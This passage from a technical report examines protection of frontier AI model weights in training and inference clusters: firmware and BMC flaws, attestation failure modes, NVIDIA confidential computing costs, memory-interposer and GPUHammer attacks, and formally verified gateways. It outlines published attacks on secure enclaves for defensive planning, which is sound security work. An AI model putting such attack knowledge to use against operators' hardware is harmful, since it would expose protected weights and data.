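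Some of the flaws are in OpenBMC, open-source firmware that NVIDIA, Intel, Google and Supermicro all use in some products. Sharing code lets more people check it, but a mistake in it affects several suppliers at once. runZero, the company Moore co-founded, published an account of critical OpenBMC flaws in September (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*). According to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*, Cisco also disclosed a flaw that let a remote attacker change any user's password on its controllers. It had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

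An air-gapped cluster escapes the internet scans, but the corporate networks had the higher rate of exposure. There is also a route inside each server. Many BMCs accept commands from their own server's operating system without a password, so someone who takes over one server gets its BMC as well, and from there can try the others on the management network. Operators can close much of this off:

- give BMCs their own network port, since some servers share one with ordinary traffic
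- switch off the internal channel if nothing needs it
- replace IPMI with Redfish, a newer protocol, and factory passwords with long random ones
- use a root of trust outside the BMC to measure its firmware before it starts

#### UEFI and rented servers

An attacker who controls the BMC can go on to compromise UEFI. Guo and Tomlinson identify renting the whole server as a second route. They say that UEFI malware can hide either on a drive's boot partition or in a flash chip on the motherboard. LoJax, discovered in 2018, was the first flash-chip UEFI malware known to be used in real attacks, and researchers linked it to Russian military intelligence.

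Attackers can also target BMCs by renting machines. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that one customer of a cloud provider could leave altered BMC firmware on a server for the next customer. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed that users with permission to set up a server could send commands to its BMC through the provider's own management software. A laboratory that trains on rented machines should ask who used them previously, and should ask for a full attestation before loading anything valuable.

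### How a bad machine passes

Attestation shows that a device loaded certain code. Everything else rests on what the operator knows about that code.

Signed code can have a flaw that attestation doesn't detect. A server with the vulnerable MegaRAC firmware would have passed attestation on March 10, 2025, and would still have passed after an attacker used the flaw to log in, because the firmware was exactly what AMI had shipped. Once a serious flaw becomes known, the operator has to remove that version from the approved list and then quickly update the machines that still run it, because they lose their keys.

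An attacker may also reinstall an old, vulnerable version. BlackLotus, UEFI malware that criminals sold from 2022, got past Secure Boot on fully updated computers by installing an old Windows boot program that was vulnerable but still validly signed. Some devices prevent this by keeping a counter that can only go up and rejecting any firmware with a lower number. Once the counter goes up, an operator can't return to the old version if the new one slows down training or crashes the GPUs, so it should test the new version on a few dozen servers before raising the counter on the rest.

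Stolen signing keys are worse for secure boot than for measured boot. In 2023 extortionists published files from the computer maker MSI that included private keys for signing firmware. Secure boot on affected products cannot distinguish malware signed with such a key from a real update. Measured boot still records a different hash for the malware, which won't match any on the list of approved hashes. Replacing a stolen key is slow because the matching public key is in every device, sometimes in a part of the chip that can't be rewritten.

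Measurements taken at start-up also can't detect what happens afterward. One of the flaws that NVIDIA found let an attacker run code in the BMC's memory during a login attempt. Such code can run without changing the flash memory, so the hashes stay correct. Restarting the BMC removes the code, and on many servers this doesn't interrupt the main processors. An operator could therefore restart every BMC once a week with little disruption to training, although an attacker who still had a way in would return.

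Another failure is that some vendors don't publish the correct hashes, known as reference values. The operator can take hashes from a few machines it believes are clean and compare the others with those. Among thousands of servers, this catches one that differs from the rest, but it can't catch firmware altered at the factory for the whole order, because every machine matches. The purchase contract should require the vendor to supply reference values, and to supply new ones *before* each update. This is the easiest of the five failures to fix, and it needs no new technology.

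### The arithmetic of a large cluster

A cluster with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. The contents of a server vary, but a plausible one has these devices to measure:

| Device | Per server | In the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| UEFI firmware | 1 | 12,500 |
| BMC | 1 | 12,500 |
| GPUs | 8 | 100,000 |
| Network cards for training traffic | 8 | 100,000 |
| Other network cards | 2 | 25,000 |
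| Switch chips between GPUs | 2 | 25,000 |
| Drives | 10 | 125,000 |
| Total | 32 | 400,000 |

Suppose that the operator checks each device once a day and that one check in 10,000 fails on an honest device, perhaps because it answered too late. That gives

400,000 ÷ 10,000 = 40 false alarms a day.

Daily checks produce 40 false alarms a day, which take up 20 hours of staff time at half an hour each. Hourly checks would produce 960 a day, and the staff would soon stop reading them.

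The chance that all 400,000 devices pass on the same day is about e⁻⁴⁰, so if training could start only when every device passed, it would effectively never start. The operator instead has to replace the servers that fail with spares. This costs little, because forty servers are only 0.32% of the cluster. If the hardware cost $3 billion and lasts four years, leaving them idle for a day wastes about $6,600.

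Checking a failed device a second time removes most of the random errors. If the two results are independent, an uncompromised device fails both checks once in 100 million cases, or about once every 250 days across the cluster. The operator should still keep the first result, because malware that restored the genuine firmware between the two checks would pass the second. A device that repeatedly fails the first check and passes the second is worth investigating.

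Large jobs also restart too often to check every device each time. At the rate Meta reported, a job of this size would be interrupted about 80 times a day, so measuring all 400,000 devices at each restart would produce 32 million checks and 3,200 false alarms a day. It makes more sense to measure only the servers that were repaired, replaced or restarted, and to give every other machine keys that expire after a day. An altered machine could then keep working for up to a day before its keys expire and it has to be checked again.

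A firmware update can be worse than random errors because it can make thousands of uncompromised machines fail the check at once. If technicians install new GPU firmware before anyone has added its hash to the approved list, all 100,000 GPUs fail and the cluster stops. The safe order is to approve the new hash, update the servers and then remove the old hash. At 500 servers a day, the update takes 25 days. During that time, a single shared list would accept either version on any server, so an attacker could move an updated server back to the old firmware and still pass the check. A list of the version each server should currently have makes the rollback detectable, provided that the attacker can't edit the list.

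## Protecting the weights while chips compute on them

A server that passes attestation receives the key to decrypt the weights. Encryption can protect the weights on a drive or a network cable, but an accelerator has to compute on the decrypted numbers because methods for calculating on encrypted ones are far too slow for a model with a trillion parameters. Once the server decrypts the weights, anyone who can read its memory can copy them. On an ordinary server, that includes an administrator or malware with an administrator's rights.

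Confidential computing makes the weights much harder to steal while chips compute on them. The hardware blocks the operating system and administrators from accessing the memory that holds the weights, so a stolen administrator password is no longer enough to get them.

### How a confidential workload starts

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. To provide it, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs must be paired with an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

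A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The program that runs it, the hypervisor, can normally read everything inside. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. A workload then starts like this:

1. The CPU starts the protected virtual machine and measures the software in it.
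2. The GPU boots in confidential mode. It runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it blocks outside access to a protected region of its own memory.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a session key, using a method that keeps the key secret even from someone who reads all their messages.
4. The CPU and the GPU each produce an attestation report, and a server checks both.
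5. If both pass, a key server sends the virtual machine the key to the weights. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again with the session key and puts them in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer.
6. The GPU fetches the encrypted weights from the bounce buffer, decrypts them in its protected region and starts computing. Results go back the same way.

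When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU clears its state and the session keys disappear.

In the fifth step, the weights pass through the CPU before they reach the GPU, so an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection doesn't have to attack the GPU.

The encryption between CPU and GPU is strong. It uses AES-GCM, a standard method that mixes a counter into every message, so the same data looks different each time it crosses the link. Each message also carries a tag that reveals any change. Resending a recorded message fails because the receiver keeps its own count and accepts only the next number.

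Confidential mode also blocks every path from the BMC to the data, though the BMC can still read the GPU's health. The GPU turns off its hardware debugging port, and it turns off its performance counters because a program's timing can reveal what it is processing. Engineers use those counters to find out why a job is slow, so NVIDIA provides a development mode that leaves them on. A cluster's attestation server should reject any GPU that reports this mode during real work.

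### What each generation encrypts

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD CPU | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD CPU | Inside the protected domain |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Access blocked, not encrypted | Access blocked, accounts differ on encryption | Unclear |
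| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |

Hopper left NVLink unencrypted for speed, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A model that needs several H100s in one server therefore sends readable data between them. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, but only for groups of up to eight GPUs. GB300 racks join 72 GPUs over NVLink, so the eight-GPU mode would cover only a fraction of one rack.

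For Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises a single security domain that spans a rack's 72 GPUs, its 36 CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat describes this as "encrypting every bus", meaning every link between chips. Independent researchers will need time with the hardware to test these claims.

Accounts differ on how NVIDIA's GPUs protect their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's memory is unprotected and that Blackwell encrypts it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how both generations block access to the memory, but they do not clearly claim that Blackwell also encrypts its contents. Encryption matters if an attacker can open the chip's package, because blocking access only stops requests that go through the chip. A laboratory that plans for such attackers should get a written answer from NVIDIA about memory encryption before ordering.

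A training cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 1,400 Rubin racks, and even if every rack is fully protected, traffic between racks needs its own encryption. The design in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* does not cover network or storage security outside the enclave, flaws in the application, or denial-of-service attacks.

### How much it slows the cluster down

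Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reporting a small slowdown, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection works. The table combines their results with NVIDIA's own test and an older test on an H100.

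| Job | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, tuned software | 1 B200 | Under 1% less output |
| Inference, tuned software | 4 B200s | 1.5% less output |
| Inference, tuned software | 8 B200s | About 3% less output |
| Inference, tuned software, short answers | 8 B200s | 14% less output |
| Inference, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% less output |
| Inference, NVIDIA's test | B300s | 1.0–7.5% less output |
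| Inference, swapping models in and out | 1 H100 | 31–41% less output |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Steps 10–13% longer |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | Steps 24% longer |

The GPU's arithmetic is hardly any slower. The time goes on communication, and how much a job loses depends on how much it communicates.

In inference, most of the loss comes from the CPU handing work to the GPU. Each handover takes about 12 microseconds longer when the commands are encrypted, so the extra time per step is

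number of handovers × 12 µs.

One common serving program made about 185 handovers to produce each new token for a batch of users. These handovers add roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step, making it about 50% longer. Engineers can avoid this delay by recording a long sequence of operations and submitting it all at once. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, this method reduced the ratio of protected to unprotected step time from 2.41 to 1.04. They had to patch standard serving software to reach the best results in the table, so a laboratory that only switches on confidential mode should expect the worse ones.

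NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. That is better than typical, since the average loss of output across the 14 settings it lists was 3.9%. The H100 result in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is much worse because the server kept loading different models, and each load had to cross the encrypted link. A cluster that keeps one model in GPU memory largely avoids this slowdown.

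Training costs more because GPUs constantly exchange data. Encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10% to 18% in the B200 tests. Before Blackwell's details were public, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) had estimated that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take

900 × 10⁹ bytes/s × 75 operations per byte ÷ 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations/s ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power, energy or board space. The chip can therefore spare the resources for encryption, but the measured loss in bandwidth is several times larger than that figure. Software can reduce the loss somewhat. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) proposes changing how much data the GPUs send in each exchange.

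If training steps take 13% longer, the cluster does 11.5% less work in the same time. For hardware that costs $3 billion and lasts four years, that is a loss of about $86 million a year. A laboratory might accept this to protect its best model, but probably not for every experiment.

#### Links between servers

These measurements all come from single servers, but the largest slowdown in a training cluster may come from the network between servers. Network cards normally write straight into another machine's GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid report that Blackwell's confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU. They did not measure the resulting slowdown.

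In a rough calculation based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama example that Raffi and colleagues modeled, each GPU contributes 4.4 GB of gradients to the exchange and sends almost twice that, about 8.8 GB, around the ring. A 400-gigabit-per-second network card could carry this in 0.18 seconds. Sending it through the CPU would take at least 0.9 seconds, because the encrypted link between CPU and GPU carries only about 10 GB a second. That delay is tolerable once in a 20-second step. But a replica's GPUs also exchange slices of the model between servers many times during each step, and the same fivefold slowdown there would delay training far more.

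A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), would restore the shortcut by letting GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly. The CPU, the GPU, the network card and any switches between them must all support it. Asad and Grunseid report that the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that current efforts focus mainly on inference, although training clusters hold equally sensitive assets. A laboratory training a frontier model under confidential computing in 2026 would be among the first to test it at that scale.

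### The memory attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the CPU side of confidential computing. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. GPUHammer, an attack published earlier that year, needs no physical access and threatens a model's integrity rather than its secrecy.

| Attack | Access | What the researchers obtained | Equipment | Reply |
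|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical, older DDR4 memory | An attestation key from Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical, older DDR4 memory | Protected data on Intel SGX, false attestation on AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Physical, current DDR5 memory, plus control of the operating system | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including some attestation keys | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: no fix planned |
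| GPUHammer | Ability to run programs on the same GPU | Flipped bits in another user's model | None beyond GPU time | NVIDIA: turn on error correction |

(SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.)

TEE.fail is the most relevant attack for a new cluster because it works on current servers and affects the GPU. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology found that attestation keys taken from the CPU also let an attacker compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without any protection. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the keys came from fully updated machines with trusted status, so ordinary patching would not have prevented their theft.

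SC Media traces the weakness to AES-XTS, the method that both Intel and AMD CPUs use to encrypt memory. AES-XTS is deterministic: the same value in the same place always gives the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize repeats without knowing the key. The link to the GPU does not have this problem, because its messages include a counter. Keeping a separate counter for every block of a server's memory would take up memory and slow the server down.

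Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, which an intelligence service could always afford. At under $1,000, a criminal or a single dishonest technician can afford it too. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires the attacker to compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system. This requirement is a second barrier for an outsider, but not for whoever runs the server, who already controls the kernel.

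#### What a stolen attestation key is worth

An attestation key is more valuable to a thief than one server's data because he could use it to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one and request the weights from the key server.

Newer schemes for controlling weights inherit this problem. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that keeps a model's weights encrypted until the receiving servers meet the developer's conditions and lets the developer withdraw access later. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. OPAQUE acknowledges such attacks and does not claim to have solved them. Its public test suite runs 91 checks on the protocol's logic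 but skips the cryptographic check of the GPU, so adopters must test their own hardware separately.

A laboratory can limit the damage by having the key server accept only the individual CPUs that the laboratory recorded on delivery, which makes a key from any other server of the same model useless. Putting the key server inside the weight enclave also means that a forged report has to come from inside the enclave. The remaining danger is that someone who can reach the enclave's network uses a key from one of the cluster's own servers.

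### Attacks through software

Confidential computing has also failed without anyone opening a server. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists several cases. In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered data. In 2024, TDXdown and Heckler attacked TDX, and HyperTheft extracted a model's weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in AMD chips that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions.

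CacheWarp and the microcode flaw are easier to manage than TEE.fail because AMD could patch them. AMD also added ciphertext hiding to its newest server processors, so the hypervisor can no longer observe encrypted memory. TEE.fail bypasses this protection by using an interposer to read the memory traffic directly.

Very frequent access to one part of a memory chip can disturb neighboring cells and flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. Banerjee and colleagues outlined in 2024 how such flips could corrupt a model's weights. University of Toronto researchers demonstrated this with GPUHammer on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, where one flipped bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single error. Training accelerators use a different type of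 memory and normally have error correction on, so the result does not directly apply to them.

*PAGE404* (October 2026) describes an attack on hardware closer to a training cluster's, the GH200, which combines an NVIDIA CPU and a Hopper GPU. Operators can divide the GPU into isolated instances for different users, but the instances share the hardware that moves blocks of memory between CPU and GPU, and an attacker in one instance can exploit this to break the isolation. The reviewers praised the depth of the analysis but said that stronger attacks, such as recovering a language model's inputs or outputs, would have improved the paper, and that it was unclear whether the method works on other systems.

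Both GPU attacks need a hostile program on the same GPU as the victim. A cluster that gives each job whole GPUs and runs only signed code next to the weights has little exposure to either attack. A laboratory that rents out spare capacity or runs untested code from AI agents should keep that work on separate GPUs.

### Who can open the server

Intel and AMD explicitly exclude physical attacks on memory from the protection they promise. In NVIDIA's document, Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated" ones as out of scope, and they give interposers on memory as an example of the basic kind. But on Hopper and Blackwell servers, Intel or AMD encrypts the CPU's memory. A buyer who reads only NVIDIA's document would therefore expect protection against a TEE.fail-style device that neither CPU maker promises.

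This leaves a gap where states are strong, even though RAND's benchmark for stopping state attackers includes confidential computing. How serious the gap is depends on who runs the site.

In a laboratory's own cluster, guards and escorts have to provide the protection that the chips lack. At eight repair visits a day, the rate estimated earlier for a job on 100,000 GPUs, technicians would open servers about 2,900 times a year, and an ordinary repair takes much longer than three minutes. The rule that two people must always be present therefore protects the encryption as well as the hardware. Servers can also detect when someone opens the case. If they then erase their keys and must pass a full inspection before rejoining the cluster, an attacker has to plant the device and also get it past that inspection.

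Weights are harder to protect on rented machines. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026, so that frontier developers could run sensitive workloads on other companies' dedicated servers. Banerjee and colleagues count physical access as the most powerful of four kinds of access and note that a platform's owner may have it. An owner can work on the hardware undisturbed for weeks, and a government may be able to order the owner to do so. Confidential computing on rented servers protects well against the owner's ordinary staff and hackers who take over the management software, but only weakly against an owner who cooperates with a state. A laboratory should therefore not put its most valuable weights on such servers unless its own people guard the racks.

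### What the SL5 standard asks of chips

The SL5 standard's answer is an accelerator that protects itself even if everything around it is hostile. Data should arrive encrypted from its origin, and only the accelerator should decrypt it. Before anything leaves for a place where the host server could read it, the accelerator should encrypt it again. For this, *Security Architecture Overview* sets out five requirements:

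- a built-in root of trust with its own identity and key storage
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls, whatever software the host runs
- encrypted links between accelerators
- tamper protection for the cores and memory that hold unencrypted data
- a check that only authorized code runs

Blackwell only partly meets these requirements. Each GPU has its own signing key from the factory, and the GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, but only in groups of up to eight. The memory isolation and code checks rely on the CPU's protected virtual machine, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protections weakens them too. Blackwell also falls short on tamper protection, because NVIDIA does not promise that the chip will resist sophisticated physical attacks. Laboratories have to ask vendors for such features while a chip is being designed, and most have little leverage during a GPU shortage. Google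 and Amazon design their own accelerators, so they could set these requirements themselves.

The standard also identifies a weakness that perfect isolation would not fix. In a composition attack, an attacker combines individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. For example, a cluster has legitimate programs that copy blocks of memory and others that send out finished answers. An attacker who can choose their order and inputs might use a copying program to copy weights to the place from which a sending program takes its answers. Checking signatures would not reveal the attack, because every program is validly signed. Two proposals address this problem.

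#### Ascend-CC

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, does not require the model's owner to trust the CPU. The accelerator controls access to its own memory. Its firmware attests the sequence of tasks, so reordering permitted operations is as detectable as changing one of them.

This would block the route TEE.fail uses. The CPU would handle only encrypted weights, and its attestation key would no longer give access to anything. The accelerator would hold the weights in high-bandwidth memory, which shares a package with the processor and has no slot for an interposer. A state with a good chip laboratory might still get at the weights, but it would take longer than three minutes and cost more than $1,000.

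Ascend-CC is promising but still a research design. An American laboratory is very unlikely to buy Huawei chips to protect itself from Chinese intelligence, so another chip maker would have to adopt the idea. Training would also require changes to software that now runs on the CPU. For example, Meta's recovery copies pass through CPU memory, so the accelerators would have to encrypt them first and agree on keys with whichever accelerators replaced the failed ones.

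#### Fused kernels

A kernel here is a program that runs on a GPU. A large model normally runs as a long series of small kernels, but engineers can merge, or fuse, many of them into a few large ones. *Security Architecture Overview* suggests allowing only fused kernels that someone has verified not to leak data, individually or in combination.

Fusing helps because it leaves fewer combinations to check. With 200 permitted kernels, there are

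200³ = 8 million

possible sequences of three. With five there are 125. The inputs to each kernel still matter, so the real task is larger than counting sequences, but it becomes small enough to attempt. Fewer kernels also mean fewer handovers from the CPU, each of which costs an extra 12 microseconds in confidential mode, so this is a rare security measure that might make the cluster faster.

A laboratory can start on this without waiting for a chip maker. Engineers already fuse kernels for speed, but verifying that a set of them cannot leak is still a proposal. The extra work would fall mainly on researchers, because they change their training code often and every change to a kernel would require another verification. The approach therefore suits a settled model design better than one a team is still experimenting with. It also does not stop someone from reading the memory physically, so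 it can only supplement the hardware measures.

### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical solution, which they call a secure weight module. This sealed device would store the weights and do all the computing on them. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in comparable devices called hardware security modules, which use a key on request but never reveal it. Similarly, the weight module would accept requests and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

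A confidential GPU server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A module built only for inference would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and its chip would support only the operations that inference needs. One part of its memory would accept the weights once and could not be changed afterward. A separate part would hold inputs and results, and the connections between the two would be fixed. An independent monitor would check for invalid operations, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open the enclosure. A chip this simple might be easier to prove correct than a general-purpose GPU.

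The parts differ in how far along they are:

- **Tamper resistance.** The highest existing standards for cryptographic devices were not written with top-priority state operations in mind. Leading firms estimate that resistance to such attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop.
- **The interface.** Nobody yet knows how to limit what answers reveal about a model in the way that cryptographers can for keys. The module could return only the likeliest tokens, add noise or watch for suspicious queries, but distillation would remain possible to some degree.
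- **The complete module.** Gekker and colleagues expect it to be several years from production.

Size is another difficulty, because today's hardware security modules contain fairly simple chips and this one would need the equivalent of a full GPU. NVIDIA allowed each GPU 1,100 watts in its B300 test, and a sealed enclosure would have to let out that much heat without giving an attacker a way in. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so a 2 TB model would need 11 modules with that much memory, connected by encrypted links. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss.

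The module as proposed would not protect a training run. Its memory accepts weights only once, but training changes them at every step. Training also needs far more kinds of operation than inference. A laboratory could use secure weight modules for finished models, but it would still have to train those models on GPUs kept under guard, with CPUs whose makers do not promise protection against physical attacks.

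## Proving critical hardware and software correct

Many of the defenses described so far rely on a small piece of code being correct. An attestation server, for example, has to withhold keys from every machine that fails its check. Supermicro needed three rounds of patches to get a signature check right. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a component meets its specification, gives stronger evidence than testing.

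### A gateway with one rule

Suppose that everything leaving the weight enclave passes through one small computer, the gateway. A separate review server reads each outgoing message and approves it by signing its hash. The gateway has one rule: no message from the weight side leaves without a valid approval. As a specification, the rule reads:

The gateway sends a message *m* only after it has received *m* together with an approval *a* for which valid(*a*, *m*) is true.

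Here valid(*a*, *m*) means that *a* is the review server's signature on the hash of *m*. The engineer then builds a model, a simplified description of the gateway that keeps only what matters for the rule. This one has three states:

1. **Empty.** When a message *m* arrives with an approval *a*, the gateway moves to Holding.
2. **Holding.** The gateway checks the signature. If valid(*a*, *m*) is true, it moves to Approved. Otherwise it deletes the message and returns to Empty.
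3. **Approved.** The gateway sends *m* and returns to Empty.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. The invariant is that whenever the gateway is in the Approved state, it has received a valid approval for the message it holds. This is true at the start because the gateway begins in the Empty state. Only one step leads into Approved, and the gateway takes it only when the approval is valid. Since the gateway sends messages only from Approved, every message it sends has a valid approval, regardless of the order of messages or how long the gateway runs.

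This proof covers only the model, while the real gateway might run 2,000 lines of C. A second proof, called a refinement proof, must show that the code can do only what the model does. Suppose a programmer left the message *m* in memory that the weight side can still write to. An attacker could submit a harmless status report, wait for the signature check, and replace the report with a slice of the weights before the gateway sent it. No step in the model changes *m*, so the engineer could not complete the refinement proof and would find the flaw while looking for the reason.

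Testing could easily miss it, because the attacker has to overwrite the message at just the right moment. Even a flaw that doesn't depend on timing can escape a huge number of tests. If the gateway misbehaves for only one value of a 64-bit field, a billion random tests a second for a year would have a

3.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 0.17%

chance of hitting that value.

Testing is still useful for checking what a proof assumes. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that Csmith, a program that feeds random code to C compilers, found 325 bugs in various compilers. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but only in an unproved part and in its model of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no case in which the proved part produced wrong code.

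### What a proof costs

The best evidence on how much work such a proof takes comes from seL4, a microkernel that researchers in Australia built and proved correct. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that decides which program may use which memory and devices. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and its first complete proof, in 2009, ran to 200,000 lines. The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*.

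Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) break down the work in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code follows its specification | 20.5 |
| Proving that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proving that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

Nine of the 20.5 person-years went into general tools that other projects can reuse. The kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code, and Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar new kernel would cost $127 per line. An industry rule of thumb they cite is $1,000 per line for software certified at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, though that certification gives weaker assurance than the proof. At $127 per line, the 2,000-line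 gateway would cost about $250,000, less than 0.01% of the cost of a $3 billion cluster.

Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 others before the team began verification in earnest. Most were simple mistakes, such as comparing a signal from the interrupt controller with the wrong value, but many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Systematic testing would presumably have found more than 16 defects, so the comparison somewhat overstates verification's advantage.

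Klein and colleagues also list what they did not prove. They assumed that the processor works as described, that the handwritten assembly code is right, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. They left about 1,200 lines of boot code unverified. The project's claim of no violations since 2009 covers only the properties it verified, so a bug in the boot code wouldn't contradict it. A buyer also has to check which processors the proofs cover. In 2014 the kernel ran on Intel's x86 processors, but the proofs applied only to two generations of Arm.

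### Red teams against proved systems

Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). It paid professional attackers to break into drones and other vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the vehicles' software. Each time, the attackers had six weeks, all the documentation and the source code.

The attackers broke into every vehicle in its original state. They made a small quadcopter ignore its operator while it was flying, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked proper authentication. The attackers failed to break into the new version.

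The next test is closer to what a training cluster needs. The researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's main computer into two partitions, with the critical software in one and an ordinary Linux system running a camera in the other. They gave the attackers full administrator rights in the Linux partition. The attackers destroyed the camera software but could not break out of the partition or affect the flight. An unmanned Boeing helicopter with a similar design also withstood the attacks. In February 2017, it flew safely with a pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main computer.

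Most of the software on these vehicles had no proof of correctness, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the design made one unnecessary. Only one component held the cryptographic keys, and every command had to pass through it to reach the flight controls. An attacker who took over the network software could interfere with encrypted messages but could not forge a command. The gateway could use the same design. If the signature checker is the only program connected to the outbound port, and a kernel that has been proved correct enforces this, the engineers don't have to prove the logging software or the network driver on the weight side correct.

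These results are impressive, but Fisher and her coauthors managed the program, and the tests were much easier to withstand than a state's attack would be. Physical attacks were out of scope, and everyone assumed that the hardware was correct. The testers had six weeks, about as long as RAND's second-lowest class of attacker would spend, though that class would not start with administrator rights as the testers did. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the proof about messages protected the drone only against malformed ones, so harmful commands in the correct format could still get through.

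### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes designing an entire site around these methods. The site would be an SL5 facility, running finished models and protecting them against the most advanced states. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024 but now says such a facility can be built with proven technologies. The two judgments probably differ mainly because the new design has a much narrower purpose than an ordinary data center.

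The design divides the facility into strictly separated realms. Data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, control the flow of information. A simple data diode is an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who takes over the computers at both ends still can't send anything backward, because the receiving end has no transmitter.

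Diodes make communication less convenient. On an ordinary network, the receiver confirms each packet of data and the sender repeats any that went missing. A diode can't carry confirmations, so the sender has to add redundancy in advance. If one packet in 1,000 disappears at random, sending three copies reduces the loss to

0.001³ = one in a billion.

The lack of confirmations also has a security benefit, because an attacker could hide stolen data in their timing or contents.

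A site that answers questions needs both inbound and outbound paths. A diode that carries answers out could also carry weights out, because it controls the direction of the data but not its content. The outbound path therefore still needs an egress limit and a check on what passes, such as the gateway.

RAND calls for formally verified protocols for messages that cross between realms. A protocol is a set of rules for which messages each side may send and when. A designer could prove, for example, that the realm holding the weights replies to a request only with a single answer of limited length. That proof would cover the protocol's design, but the software implementing it would need its own refinement proof.

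RAND describes its method as running from concept to circuit. Designers start with what the facility has to do and carry the security requirements down to the electronics. They include only the features the job needs, which leaves less to prove correct, and they use formal methods on the components that most need assurance.

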